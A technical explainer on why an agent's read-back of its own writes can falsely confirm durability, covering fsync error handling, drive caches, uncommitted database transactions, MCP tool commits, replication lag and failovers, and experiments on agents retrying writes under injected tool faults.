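Calling fsync later from a separate command gives weaker evidence that the data was written. Before version 4.13, Linux could lose write errors. According to the PostgreSQL wiki, versions 4.13 and 4.15 reported only errors that happened after the program had opened the file, which didn't suit PostgreSQL because it sometimes closes files and leaves the fsync to another process. Version 4.14 and all versions from 4.16 on report an earlier, unreported error to a program that opens the file afterwards, but only once, and the kernel can discard the error if no program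 has the file open. An agent that writes in one tool call and runs fsync in the next has the same problem as PostgreSQL. If a backup program calls fsync on the file in between, the backup program may receive the error, and the agent's call will then succeed. In the Linux kernel mailing list's *fsync.2* discussion, developers confirmed that a later fsync without an error doesn't mean the data was written.

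*fsync() after open() is an elaborate no-op*, by a developer of the OpenZFS file system, takes a stricter view. It argues that under the POSIX standard, which many operating systems follow, a successful fsync covers only writes made through the same open file. According to the Linux manual, fsync covers all of the file's modified data, but a script that has to run on several systems can't rely on that. The developer also says that after a failed fsync, the data is in an unknown state, and reading it back through the same file can't show what that state is.

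The agent should therefore write the data again, not just repeat the fsync. Writing makes the pages dirty, so the next fsync has data to send to the disk. This is easier for an agent than for a database, since the text it wrote is usually still in its conversation. If the disk itself is failing, it's better to write to a different one. An agent with permission to read the system log can also check for failed writes there, without relying on the cached page. In the 2020 tests, all three file systems recorded every failed write in that log.

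Even a successful first fsync isn't always reliable. Ext4's data mode is one exception, and OpenZFS had another. OpenZFS's fsync is supposed to wait until the data is on disk, however long that takes. But *Why fsync() on OpenZFS can't fail (and what happens when it does)* (Norris, 2024) describes rare cases in which a group of disks failed and came back, and fsync then returned success although the data wasn't there. By June 2024, one customer was running a fix, and Norris was submitting it to the project.

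A program can also bypass the page cache by opening the file with the O_DIRECT option. In the single-page test on ext4, a direct read after the failed fsync should have returned the old contents, exposing the failure. A direct read is therefore a much better check than printing the file, though the data may still come from memory inside the drive.

Many drives, especially consumer models, have a volatile cache. The Linux kernel's *Explicit volatile write back cache control* explains that these drives report a write as complete before the data has reached permanent storage. A direct read can then return the new price from the drive's cache, and a power cut can erase that price. Borrill's *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) includes the same warning in its summary of NVMe, a common standard for solid-state drives, which says that a later read may return older data than the last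 completed write if the drive's volatile cache is on and nothing has forced the data out of it.

File systems deal with this by sending the drive a flush command, or by marking an individual write so that the drive reports completion only once the data is in permanent storage. Fsync relies on these commands, which is why direct writes still need an fsync. Some drives can save their cache when the power fails, so their cache counts as permanent storage. But PostgreSQL's *Reliability* warns that many solid-state drives don't obey flush commands by default, and recommends testing them with diskchecker.pl. It also explains that there may be a disk controller between the operating system and the drive, with a cache that loses its contents in a power cut unless it has a battery. An agent can't see any of this by reading a file, so the administrator has to test the hardware beforehand.

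Reading the file after a restart is the most direct test of durability, but the result depends on what was restarted. Restarting only the application leaves the page cache in place, so LevelDB and PostgreSQL were able to read log entries that weren't on the disk. Restarting the machine empties the page cache, but the drive's own cache may survive if the drive keeps its power throughout. After a failed write on ext4, the page in memory may be the only copy of the new data, and restarting the machine would erase it. An agent that suspects a failure should therefore save the contents somewhere else before anyone restarts the machine.

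## A database row read back inside the transaction that wrote it

An agent can see a database row that will soon disappear if it reads the row inside the transaction that wrote it. This can happen even when all the hardware and software work as designed, whereas reading a file back from memory misleads an agent only if something then fails, such as the disk or the power.

In SQL, the language that PostgreSQL, MySQL and many other databases use, BEGIN opens a transaction, COMMIT makes its changes final and ROLLBACK discards them. The database also discards them if the client disconnects before committing. Until the commit, other clients normally see the data without these changes.

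### One row and two connections

Suppose a customer orders a lamp by email, and the shop's agent enters the order in a PostgreSQL database. The warehouse's software has its own connection to the same database.

| Step | Agent's connection | Warehouse's connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `BEGIN;` | |
| 2 | `INSERT INTO orders (id, item) VALUES (5127, 'lamp');` reports one row inserted | |
| 3 | `SELECT item FROM orders WHERE id = 5127;` returns "lamp" | |
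| 4 | | The same `SELECT` returns no rows |
| 5 | The connection closes without a `COMMIT` | |
| 6 | | The same `SELECT` returns no rows |

Both connections get correct answers. PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation* says that a query at the default setting returns what other transactions had committed before the query began, plus any changes its own transaction has made so far. If the agent reports after step 3 that the order is in the system, the mistake will go unnoticed until the customer asks where her lamp is.

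An order number generated by the database wouldn't be better evidence. PostgreSQL takes such numbers from a counter called a sequence, and a rollback doesn't undo the counter's increase. The agent could receive the number 5127 for an order that is later rolled back, and the next order would be 5128.

While the agent can still undo a mistake with ROLLBACK, the read in step 3 shows that the database accepted the statement and filled in any default values as expected. It can't show that the transaction will commit.

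### How an agent ends up in an open transaction

Few agents would type BEGIN and forget about it. More often, the software between the agent and the database opens the transaction.

PostgreSQL itself doesn't require an explicit commit for a single statement, a behaviour known as autocommit. DoltHub (2026), whose Doltgres database imitates PostgreSQL, gives an example from psql, PostgreSQL's command-line program. A user inserts a row, then divides by zero, which causes an error. The row is still there afterwards because the insert had already committed. If a client sends several statements in one request, however, PostgreSQL treats them as one transaction, and the failed division would undo the insert too. An agent that puts an INSERT and a SELECT in one request therefore reads the row before the commit.

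Psycopg, a common Python driver for PostgreSQL, turns autocommit off by default. Its *Transactions management* page explains that any operation, even a SELECT, opens a transaction that lasts until the program commits or rolls back. In the page's example, a program counts the rows in one table, inserts a row in another and closes the connection. The driver never sends a COMMIT, so the server discards the row. Easysoft's *Why doesn't a query return recently inserted data?* quotes a user with a similar problem, who could see new data in an immediate SELECT but found it gone on a later try.

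Code that appears to commit may not do so. Psycopg's `transaction()` block commits when it ends only if no transaction was open when it began. Otherwise it creates a savepoint, a point in the open transaction that the program can later roll back to, and leaves the outer transaction open. A user who had expected the block to commit reported this problem on a PostgreSQL mailing list, in the thread *Re: psycopg3 transactions*. He changed a value from "ABCD" to "1234" and read back "1234" in Python, while psql still showed "ABCD". When he closed the Python connection, the change was gone. Next to the rows he was checking, the driver's output had included the status "INTRANS", which means the connection was still in a transaction.

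Tools made for agents can also spread a transaction over several calls. One example is Google's official Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for its cloud database Spanner. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the agent changes data with the `execute_sql` tool and must then call a separate `commit` tool. In between, it can pass the transaction's identifier to further `execute_sql` calls. An agent that inserts the lamp order, passes the same identifier with its SELECT and then stops without calling `commit` is in the situation described in step 3.

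Separating the commit from the write lets the agent, or a person supervising it, inspect the result first. *PostgreSQL Full Access MCP Server*, a tool server that lets models modify a database, also requires an explicit commit, and it has timeouts and automatic rollback. The timeouts protect other users from transactions left open, which CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, warns can block changes to a table's structure indefinitely and stop the database from clearing out old versions of rows. But if the transaction times out while the agent waits for approval, the agent can lose a row it has already read back correctly.

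### Reports from agents and their tools

The clearest account of an agent losing work this way is MyForge Labs' *mgclient autocommit silent-rollback*. Several AI subagents were labelling about 9,000 entries in Memgraph, a graph database. They sent each label through a small program that opened a connection, ran the update and closed the connection without committing. The first four batches ran about 1,262 updates. Every run finished without an error and the subagents logged "1262 entities typed", but a separate query showed no changes in the database.

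The fix was one line that turned autocommit on. After a second run, which also included further batches, the share of labelled entries rose from 28.9% to 72.8%. The account is self-published, but its explanation matches the driver behaviour that Psycopg documents. In Psycopg, a `with` block around a connection commits at the end if nothing has gone wrong, whereas in Memgraph's driver, according to MyForge Labs, it only closes the connection, which discards the work.

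MyForge Labs recommends counting the entries before and after each batch and raising an error if the count hasn't changed. This works only if the second count uses another connection or follows a commit, because a count inside the open transaction includes the uncommitted entries. The sample code also counts every entry in the database. That would catch lost insertions, but adding labels to existing entries doesn't change the count, so the check would raise an error even after a successful commit. The query that exposed the original problem counted entries with more than one label, the number the subagents were supposed to change.

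Another agent lost a row through a rollback that removed too much. JJP BE (2025), in *Rollback problem with Amazon Q + SQLcl MCP server*, describes testing Amazon's AI assistant with two tools from Oracle's MCP server, `run-sql` and `run-sqlcl`:

1. The assistant inserted a person named Wilson with `run-sql`.
2. It tried to create a savepoint with `run-sql`, which failed, and then succeeded with `run-sqlcl`.
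3. It updated one row and inserted another with `run-sql`.
4. It tried to roll back to the savepoint with `run-sqlcl`. Oracle replied that the savepoint was invalid or had never existed in that session.
5. It sent the rollback through `run-sql`, which reported no error.

The rollback should have undone only step 3, but Wilson's row disappeared as well. The post doesn't give a cause, but the tools may have used different sessions and `run-sql` may have rolled back the whole transaction. A rollback can't remove a committed row, so Wilson's row was probably never committed, and reading it back after step 1 would have shown it anyway.

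A bug in Baserow, an online database with a built-in MCP server, had the opposite effect. In the forum thread *MCP Server type issue for single/multi select*, a user of version 2.2.2 reports that every attempt to create a row through MCP returned an error even though the row had been created. By the user's analysis, the MCP tool didn't wrap its work in a transaction, so the database committed the new row immediately and a later step that required a transaction failed. Four retries produced four duplicates. Baserow's read tools still worked, so listing the table after the first error would have shown the row and made the retries unnecessary.

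### When the commit fails

An agent that sends a COMMIT can still lose a row it has read back, because the database may run some checks only at the commit. Databases normally check a constraint, such as the rule that every order must belong to an existing customer, as soon as a statement runs. In PostgreSQL, the designer of a table can declare some constraints "deferrable initially deferred", which postpones the check to the commit so that a program can insert an order before its customer. If the agent enters an order for customer 812 and that customer doesn't exist, the INSERT succeeds and the SELECT returns the order, but the COMMIT fails and the database discards the whole transaction. Running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before the commit makes PostgreSQL run the postponed checks immediately, so it is a more useful test than another SELECT.

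Conflicts with other clients can also surface at the commit. At PostgreSQL's strictest isolation level, Serializable, the transactions that commit must have the same effect as if they had run one at a time. The manual gives an example with two transactions:

- Transaction A adds up the values in class 1, gets 30 and inserts 30 as a new row in class 2.
- Transaction B adds up the values in class 2, gets 300 and inserts 300 as a new row in class 1.

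Each transaction can read back its own new row. But if either had run first, the other's total would have been different (B's would have been 330), so PostgreSQL lets one commit and rolls back the other. PostgreSQL's documentation therefore advises programs at this level not to treat data as valid until the transaction that read it has committed. The only exception is a read-only transaction that waits for a safe moment before it starts reading.

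In FoundationDB, a distributed database, the read-back may come from the client's memory rather than the server's copy of the row. FoundationDB's *FDB Read and Write Path* explains that the client library collects a transaction's operations and sends them together at the commit. Its *Developer Guide* states that reads in a transaction reflect the transaction's earlier writes. When an agent sets a value and reads it back before committing, the servers haven't received the new value, so the library must supply it from its own memory. Chroma, a database for AI applications, also offers transactions that keep writes on the client and check for conflicts only at the commit, according to Chroma's *conditional transactions*.

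A FoundationDB transaction fails to commit if it has read a value that another transaction has since changed. Reading back a value that the transaction itself wrote doesn't count as a read for this check. So if the agent reads the customer's old address and a colleague commits a correction before the agent commits the new one, the agent's commit fails. If the agent reads the address only after writing it, its commit can succeed and overwrite the colleague's correction.

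FoundationDB also doesn't support transactions longer than five seconds. A language model could easily take that long to decide on its next tool call, so a tool that holds a transaction open between calls is a poor fit for FoundationDB.

A reply to the commit request does not always mean that the transaction committed. Spanner's `commit` tool normally returns the time of the commit. It may instead return a new token, which, according to Google Cloud, means that the transaction has not committed and the agent must call `commit` again with that token. In PostgreSQL, if a statement has failed earlier in the transaction, a later COMMIT rolls everything back, and the server returns the word ROLLBACK instead of an error. An agent whose tool reports only "no error" would not detect either case.

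### When nobody knows whether it committed

If the connection drops while the agent waits for a reply to its COMMIT, the network may have lost either the request or the reply. The database discards the order if the request was lost, but has already committed it if the reply was lost. The agent sees the same error in both cases.

FoundationDB returns the error `commit_unknown_result` when a client can't tell whether its transaction committed. Its standard retry loop then runs the transaction again. This is harmless if the transaction sets an address, but if it records a deposit and the first attempt committed, the money is added twice. Reading the balance may not show whether the first attempt committed, because another deposit could have changed it too. The *Developer Guide* recommends giving each deposit a unique identifier before the first attempt and storing a record under that identifier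 in the same transaction that changes the balance. Each attempt first looks for the record and stops if it finds one.

The record is good evidence that the deposit went through, because the database commits the record and the new balance together or not at all. If the record is missing, the first attempt could in principle still commit just after the agent looks. FoundationDB's conflict rule prevents a double deposit in this case if the agent looks for the record and repeats the deposit in the same transaction. That transaction has read the place where the record belongs, so if the first attempt commits there in the meantime, the second fails and the next try finds the record. An agent that looks in one transaction and repeats the deposit in another, without looking again, could deposit the money twice.

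The method needs extra reads and writes, and records pile up if programs stop before deleting them. FoundationDB's *Automatic Idempotency* describes an option that does the same work inside the database and deletes its own records. The option is experimental, and FoundationDB doesn't recommend it for production. It also doesn't cover transactions that time out, which may have committed. The current advice is not to retry those automatically.

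### What a second connection can see

In the lamp example, the warehouse's connection would have exposed the missing commit. Whether a second connection does so depends on its isolation level.

At the "read uncommitted" level, a transaction can see changes that others haven't committed, according to AWS's documentation. At this level, even a read from a different client could find the lamp order at step 4 and give a false confirmation. PostgreSQL accepts requests for this level but treats it as "read committed", which hides uncommitted changes. MySQL and Microsoft's SQL Server allow uncommitted reads.

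A stricter isolation level can make a committed row seem to be missing. Under PostgreSQL's "repeatable read", a transaction works from a fixed snapshot of the data, taken when it runs its first query or change. If the checking connection took its snapshot before the agent committed, it won't find the order, however often it repeats the SELECT. MySQL uses this level by default. If the driver also opens a transaction on the first SELECT, a program that polls for a new row can keep missing it, because every later read uses the snapshot from the first. Ending the checking transaction and starting another one fixes this.

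### Commit first, then read

An agent can check the write reliably by committing, confirming from the reply that the commit succeeded, and then reading the row in a new transaction at "read committed" or a stricter level. If the commit really happened, a new transaction on the same connection is enough, but a different connection is safer because the read would also reveal that a commit never happened. For example, if a `transaction()` block has only released a savepoint, the original connection will still show the row, while another connection won't.

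Tools often take connections from a shared pool, so two calls may use the same connection without the agent knowing. In PostgreSQL, `pg_backend_pid()` returns the process ID of the server process handling a connection, and two open connections have different IDs. `pg_is_in_recovery()` shows whether the read went to a replica, which may not have the row yet.

A final read after the commit can find problems that the commit's success response doesn't report. In the thread *PostgreSQL commit anomaly via Railway proxy* (nimvacloud), a developer describes an inventory system that updated a stock table and added a matching row to a ledger. Inside the transaction, the program found the ledger row, and a separate trace confirmed the insertion. After the commit, the stock change was there but the ledger row was missing. The developer suspected the hosting company's connection software. Another user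 thought it more likely that the program had rolled back to a savepoint after a hidden error, or that later code had deleted the row, and suggested repeating the test on a bare table. The thread closed without an answer. As a workaround, the developer had the program check for each ledger row after the commit and reinsert any that were missing.

If the program had rolled back to a savepoint set before the insert, the row would be missing even though the commit worked correctly, because a commit makes permanent only the changes left in the transaction. An agent can't tell the cause from the missing row alone, though, and inserting it again could restore a row that another part of the program had deleted on purpose.

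Finding the row, however, shows that the database had committed it and that other clients could read it at that moment. The row may still not be on disk if the server uses asynchronous commit, and it could be lost if the primary fails and a replica without it takes over.

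## A primary database and its replicas: late reads and lost writes

A committed row can still be missing from some of a database's servers. Suppose the shop's PostgreSQL database has a primary and three replicas. The primary sends its log of changes to the replicas, which apply the changes in order. It acknowledges a commit without waiting for any replica. This arrangement, asynchronous replication, is PostgreSQL's default, according to Snowflake's *Replication*.

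After an agent changes a customer's address, a replica that hasn't applied the change yet will return the old address, which can lead the agent to conclude that the write failed. The primary will return the new address, but if it then fails before any replica has received the change, the new address is lost even though the agent's read-back seemed to confirm it.

### Three replicas and a random read

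Suppose the replicas are 50 milliseconds, 400 milliseconds and 3 seconds behind the primary, and a load balancer sends each read to one of them at random.

| Time since the commit | Replicas with the new address | Chance that a read finds it | Chance that the first of two quick reads finds it and the second misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 ms | None | 0 | 0 |
| 50 to 400 ms | One | 1/3 | 2/9 |
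| 400 ms to 3 s | Two | 2/3 | 2/9 |
| Over 3 s | All three | 1 | 0 |

One second after the commit, two of the three replicas have the new address, so a read finds it with probability 2/3. If the agent reads twice in quick succession, the probability that the load balancer picks one of those two replicas first and then the slow one is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. In that case, the agent would see the change on the first read but not on the second.

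*Reading your own writes with WAIT FOR LSN in Postgres 19* lists polling until the new value appears among the usual workarounds for lag. At one second, three quick reads find the new address at least once with probability 26/27, or about 96%, so the agent will soon stop polling. Finding the address on any replica shows that the primary committed it. But one read in three still returns the old address, and the warehouse's software may make that read. Requiring several successes in a row helps only slowly. While the slow replica still lacks the address, eight consecutive reads will all find it about 4% of the time. An agent that needs to know about every replica should query each one separately.

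Misses are weak evidence as well. Suppose that one in a hundred acknowledged changes is lost. A single miss one second after the write raises the probability that the change was lost from 1% to only about 3%, because a third of reads at that point would miss a write that succeeded. Three misses raise it to about 21% if the load balancer picks a replica anew for each read. If the agent's tool keeps one connection open, all three reads go to the same replica, and the second and third misses add no evidence.

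### Why replicas fall behind

Replication lag varies in practice. boringSQL's *read your own writes*, a blog post with measurements from a test version of PostgreSQL 19, separates the time a change takes to reach a replica's disk from the time the replica takes to apply it. Within one data centre, the change usually reaches the disk in a fraction of a millisecond. The time to apply it can grow to seconds, because a single process applies changes one at a time, and an address change may have to wait behind a bulk import.

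Reads increase the lag by competing for the replica's processor and disk. In the post's illustrative figures, the lag is 5 milliseconds with no readers, 25 milliseconds with 8 clients and more than a second with 48. A long-running query can also block a conflicting change, by default for up to 30 seconds before the replica cancels the query. For this reason, ClickHouse's managed PostgreSQL service does not allow reads from the standby servers that can replace the primary, according to ClickHouse's *High availability*. It offers separate replicas for reading.

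A read finds the new address on a replica only after the replica has applied the change, but the replica needs only to have received the change to preserve the address if the primary fails. This is because a PostgreSQL replica normally applies the log it has received before it takes over. The replica that is 3 seconds behind may already have the address in its log, so a read that doesn't find the address there doesn't show that it would be lost. A read that finds the address on a replica is better evidence that it would survive than one that finds it on the primary, because it shows that at least two servers have it.

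### When the primary fails

Amazon's ElastiCache, a service that runs in-memory data stores, offers synchronous and asynchronous writes. With either, reads from the primary normally reflect every earlier successful write. But AWS's *Consistency* warns that with asynchronous writes, a failure can lose up to 10 seconds of acknowledged writes. An agent could read a value back from the primary several times in those 10 seconds and still lose it. With synchronous writes, the service first stores each write in a log kept in several data centres, and reads from the primary stay up to date even after a failover.

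GitHub, the code-hosting company, had both late reads and lost writes within a day in October 2018. It kept data such as issues, pull requests and login details in several clusters of MySQL servers, each with one primary and up to dozens of replicas. Applications sent writes to the primary and most reads to replicas. At 22:52 UTC on 21 October, routine maintenance cut the connection between GitHub's East Coast network hub and its main East Coast data centre. The connection came back after 43 seconds, but by then, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), the failover software had started to make West Coast servers the new primaries.

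The East Coast servers had accepted a few seconds of writes that the West Coast servers lacked. One of the busiest clusters had 954 of them. By the time engineers were working on recovery, the West Coast servers had taken nearly 40 minutes of new writes that the East Coast servers lacked. GitHub chose to keep the newer writes and rebuild the East Coast databases, partly from backups. The service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

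An agent that changed an issue during those few seconds could have read the change back from the East Coast primary and then found it missing after the failover. GitHub recovered the writes from the old primaries' binary logs and reported that it had lost no user data. But when it published its analysis on 30 October, its staff were still working out which writes they could merge automatically and which they would have to raise with users, and some users had already repeated their writes.

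The late reads came the next day, 22 October. By 11:12 UTC all the primaries were back on the East Coast, but dozens of replicas were hours behind them. GitHub spread reads over a large pool of replicas, so each request had a good chance of reaching a stale one. An agent checking for a new issue could have found it on one read, missed it on the next and then found it again, as in the shop's example but over hours rather than seconds. The lag grew as people in Europe and the United States started work, and began to shrink only after GitHub added more replicas. The replicas caught up by 16:24. Engineers had predicted an earlier recovery because they assumed the replicas would catch up at a steady rate. An agent that set its polling time from recent lag would have made a similar mistake.

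### What an acknowledgement promises

PostgreSQL administrators can make the primary wait for replicas. The `synchronous_standby_names` setting lists the replicas to wait for, called synchronous standbys, and `synchronous_commit` determines how far a change must get before the server reports success. The table is based on PostgreSQL's *Write Ahead Log* and Momjian's (2020) summary in *Request for further clarification on synchronous_commit*.

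| `synchronous_commit` | What success guarantees on the primary | What it guarantees on a synchronous replica |
|---|---|---|
| `off` | Committed, but perhaps not on disk | Nothing |
| `local` | On disk | Nothing |
| `remote_write` | On disk | Handed to the operating system |
| `on` (default) | On disk | On disk |
| `remote_apply` | On disk | On disk and visible to queries |

If the list of synchronous replicas is empty, every level except `off` guarantees only that the change is on the primary's disk. The shop's database has an empty list, so its default setting protects the new address if the primary crashes and restarts, but not if the primary is permanently lost.

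With `synchronous_commit` set to `off` (asynchronous commit), every client can see a change before it is on any disk. The gap lasts at most three times `wal_writer_delay`, or 600 milliseconds at the default of 200. During that time, even a read through a second connection can't show whether the change is on disk. An agent's tool can avoid this by running `SET LOCAL synchronous_commit TO ON` inside the transaction, because PostgreSQL applies the level in effect at commit.

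Reads from a synchronous replica can still be late at the default level, `on`. boringSQL inserted rows on a primary and immediately read each one back from a replica, and 593 of 600 reads missed the new row. After the replica became synchronous, between 3 and 17 of the 600 reads missed it, depending on the run. These misses occurred because `on` waits until the change is on the replica's disk, and a read can arrive before the replica has applied it. A fault this rare could easily go unnoticed in a developer's tests.

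The `remote_apply` level closes that gap, but commits take much longer. boringSQL objects that it slows down every writer, including batch jobs whose results nobody will read from a replica. That is a good reason not to use it for the whole server, but an agent's tool could use it for a single transaction if the administrator has already listed a synchronous replica. The guarantee covers only the synchronous replicas that the primary waited for, so if just one of the shop's three replicas is synchronous, a randomly routed read can still reach one of the other two and miss the address.

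In one of ClickHouse's configurations, the primary can report success when the only acknowledgement has come from a lightweight listener, which receives the log but isn't a readable replica. The log is then in two places, but every replica may still return the old address.

MongoDB has a setting for the same purpose, called the write concern. It determines how many servers must confirm a write before the client gets an acknowledgement. A write confirmed only by the primary can be lost in a failover, but one confirmed by a majority survives as long as the new primary comes from that majority.

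### Reading from the primary

The simplest way to avoid a late read is to read from the primary. The write is there as soon as it commits, so the agent needs no token and doesn't have to wait. This adds load to the one server that has to handle all the writes, which can be a serious problem for a user-facing website, but a few checks by an agent are unlikely to matter. The larger problem for the agent is that the result, as with sticky reads, gives no evidence about the other servers.

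### Waiting for a log position

A replica can also wait until it has the change. PostgreSQL numbers each position in its log with a log sequence number, or LSN, such as 0/554D1B78. Version 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) released on 19 November, added a command that makes a replica wait until it has applied the log up to a given position. An agent's tool would use it as follows:

1. On the primary, it changes the address and commits.
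2. Still on the primary, it runs `SELECT pg_current_wal_flush_lsn();` and keeps the result, say 0/554D1B78.
3. On a replica, it runs `WAIT FOR LSN '0/554D1B78' WITH (TIMEOUT '500ms', NO_THROW);`.
4. If the answer is `success`, it reads the address from the same replica.

The other possible answers are `timeout`, when the replica didn't catch up in time, and `not in recovery`, when the server is a primary or has just become one. Like the error from Bayou's session manager, neither looks like a failed write. According to PostgreSQL's *WAIT* (2026), the command waits indefinitely unless it has a timeout, and raises an error if it times out unless it includes `NO_THROW`. Without an explicit timeout, an agent's tool call could therefore hang.

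By default, the command waits until the change is visible on the replica. With `MODE 'standby_flush'`, it waits only until the change is on the replica's disk. The agent may still be unable to read the address there, but the wait confirms that a second server has stored it, which makes it a better check against loss than reading the primary again.

boringSQL compared four ways of reading back a new row, with 1,000 attempts each by eight workers at once.

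| Method | Reads that missed the row | Median time | 99th-percentile time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read from the primary | 0 | 1.9 ms | 4.3 ms |
| Read from the replica at once | 992 | 1.8 ms | 9.2 ms |
| Pause 50 ms, then read from the replica | 0 | 53.9 ms | 62.0 ms |
| Use `WAIT FOR`, then read from the replica | 0 | 2.8 ms | 6.4 ms |

Both servers ran on one computer, so a real network would add to all these times. An agent that writes in one tool call and reads in the next would rarely read soon enough to miss 99% of its writes, but a tool that does both in one call could.

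The timeout determines where a read goes when the replica is slow. In another test, boringSQL kept the replica 50 milliseconds behind. With a 500-millisecond timeout, all 400 reads waited and went to the replica, taking a median of 53.4 milliseconds. With a 5-millisecond timeout, all 400 timed out and went to the primary, taking a median of 7.3 milliseconds. Every read found its row in both cases. But if all the replicas fall behind together, a short timeout sends all the readers to the primary at once, and a long one makes each reader hold a connection while it waits.

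MySQL has had a similar function, `SOURCE_POS_WAIT()`, for years, as *Reading your own writes with WAIT FOR LSN in Postgres 19* points out.

### How a wait can succeed and the read still fail

The log position that the agent waits for has to be read after the commit. In boringSQL's example, the log was at 0/554D1B50 just before a transaction committed and at 0/554D1B78 just after, and the 40 bytes in between held the commit record. A replica that has applied the log only up to the first position has the new row, but queries don't return it because the replica has no record yet that the transaction committed. If the agent waits for that position, the wait succeeds but the read can miss the row, which looks like strong evidence that the write failed. In September, Imseih (2026) proposed adding a warning about this to PostgreSQL's manual, in *Improve WAIT FOR read-your-writes consistency doc*.

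With `synchronous_commit` set to `off`, the position in step 2 can be too early even if it is read after the commit, because the function in that step returns how much of the log is on disk, and the commit record may not be there yet. The example on the *WAIT FOR* page of the manual for PostgreSQL's test version instead uses `pg_current_wal_insert_lsn()`, which also counts log records still in memory.

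The wait and the read must also reach the same replica. If both go through a load balancer, one replica may return `success` and another, further behind, may serve the read. An agent that waits in one tool call and reads in the next may have no control over which replica each call reaches, so it's safer for a single tool to do both on one connection.

Failovers are harder to deal with. When a replica becomes the primary, it starts a new version of the log, called a timeline, whose positions continue from roughly where the old log stopped. The command compares only the positions, not the timelines. If the shop's primary fails before passing on the new address, a replica that follows the new primary will eventually pass position 0/554D1B78 with other changes, and the wait will succeed even though the address isn't there. Unlike in the case of the early position, the row really is lost, and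 an agent that skipped step 4 because the wait succeeded would never notice.

The command must also run before the queries it is meant to help. A transaction working from a fixed snapshot can't run it, because the snapshot could delay the changes the command is waiting for. The test version of PostgreSQL 19 rejected the command in "repeatable read" transactions, but the final version accepts it before their first query. Some software also blocks the command. Ruby on Rails, a web application framework, treats any statement it doesn't recognise as a write and rejects it on read-only connections, so developers have to bypass that check.

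boringSQL also reports a few early runs in which the wait succeeded but the row stayed invisible for several hundred milliseconds. It couldn't reproduce them and suspects that its measurements mixed two clocks.

### Passing a freshness token

A log position is one kind of freshness token, and clients other than the one that made the write can use it too. The shop's agent could send the position to the warehouse's software with the order, and the warehouse could then wait for the new address before printing a label. If the warehouse holds several positions from the same database, the highest covers them all. It must compare them as positions rather than text, because 0/9000000 is earlier than 0/10000000 but sorts after it as text. The token doesn't guarantee that the warehouse will see anyone else's later writes, so it could still miss a correction that a colleague made to the address a moment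 later.

Vault is HashiCorp's system for storing passwords and other secrets. Only one server in a Vault cluster, the active node, can write to storage. Others, called performance standbys, can answer reads from their own copies and pass writes on to the active node. HashiCorp's *Vault Eventual Consistency* explains that a client can miss its own write even if it always uses the same standby, because the standby may answer the next read before the change has come back to it. Staying with one server therefore helps only if that server performs the write itself.

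Since version 1.7, Vault Enterprise has returned a token in the `X-Vault-Index` header of every response to a request that changes storage. A client can then read in one of three ways.

| Headers sent with the read | What happens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `X-Vault-Forward: active-node` | The active node always answers | More load on the active node |
| The token, with `X-Vault-Inconsistent: forward-active-node` | The active node answers if the standby lacks the write | More load when standbys lag |
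| The token alone | Vault returns error 412 if the server lacks the write, and the client tries again | A delay, and code to handle the retry |

The third option suits an agent best because the server returns error 412 when it isn't up to date, and an agent can't confuse that with a missing secret. It is also the only option that helps when the client reads from a second cluster that copies the first. HashiCorp's library for the Go programming language automatically repeats the read after a 412 error. The two forwarding options are off until an administrator turns them on with `allow_forwarding_via_header`.

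When a Vault standby handles a login, it has the active node store the new credentials and then waits up to two seconds for that change to reach its own copy. If the change doesn't arrive in time, the standby completes the request anyway and adds a warning to the response. A tool that passes on only the status code would hide this warning from the agent.

Amazon's Aurora database can make a read wait for earlier writes without the client handling a token. Its Global Database option copies data asynchronously from a primary region to others, and servers in those other regions can forward writes to the primary. AWS's *Consistency is the new latency* describes two consistency levels for later reads. At the SESSION level, a read waits until the session's own forwarded writes have been copied back to its region. At the GLOBAL level, it waits until the region has caught up with the primary as of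 the moment the read began.

In an invented example from the same article, an agent in the United States sets a product's stock to 500 during a flash sale. The copy in Mumbai is two seconds behind, so a second agent there reads a stock of 0, announces that the product has sold out and stops the sale. The SESSION level wouldn't have helped, because the second agent had made no writes of its own to wait for. The GLOBAL level would have helped, but the read would have had to wait for about as long as the lag. An agent that checks only its own write can use SESSION, but one that acts on what other agents have written needs GLOBAL or a token from those agents.

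### Reading what a majority holds

Databases offer two kinds of majority read, and each prevents a different error. One kind prevents a read from missing an acknowledged write. Amazon Keyspaces, a service compatible with the Cassandra database, keeps three copies of the data and acknowledges a write once two of them, a majority, have it. A read at the level LOCAL_QUORUM also checks two copies. Under Vogels's rule, it can't miss the write because the two copies written plus the two copies read add up to more than three. A read at LOCAL_ONE checks only one copy, which may be the one that lacks the write.

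A MongoDB read with "majority" read concern returns only data that most of the servers already have, so a new address that appears in such a read will normally survive a failover. But the read can miss a write that the primary acknowledged by itself, because the other servers haven't confirmed it yet. If the agent's write also required acknowledgment from a majority of servers, a "majority" read from the primary should find it, but one from a replica can still come too early and miss it.

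Amazon S3, a widely used file storage service, no longer needs these precautions for an ordinary read-back. It used to return older versions of a file for a while after someone replaced it, and a lot of published advice still recommends pausing before reading. S3 moved to strong consistency in December 2020, so a read that starts after a successful write returns that write or a newer one. Copies that S3 makes in other regions can still lag, as can a cache placed in front of it.

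## Experiments with agents that check before they retry

In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents repeat a write that has already worked, for example by emailing or charging a customer twice. Most injected faults into simulated tools and kept a hidden record of what the tools did so they could count the duplicates.

### A wrapper that checks for the effect

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish between a tool call's response, which the agent receives, and its effect on the system behind the tool. They call a tool "atomic" if its response always describes the effect correctly. Their simulated tools were non-atomic in four ways, with probabilities that depended on the fault level.

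| Fault | What happens | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server starts or finishes the action, but the agent gets a timeout | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Delayed visibility | The change takes effect, but a read returns the old state | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Partial success | Only some of the changes take effect, perhaps with a success response | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| Conflict | The action fails because another program has changed the data | 2% | 5% | 10% |

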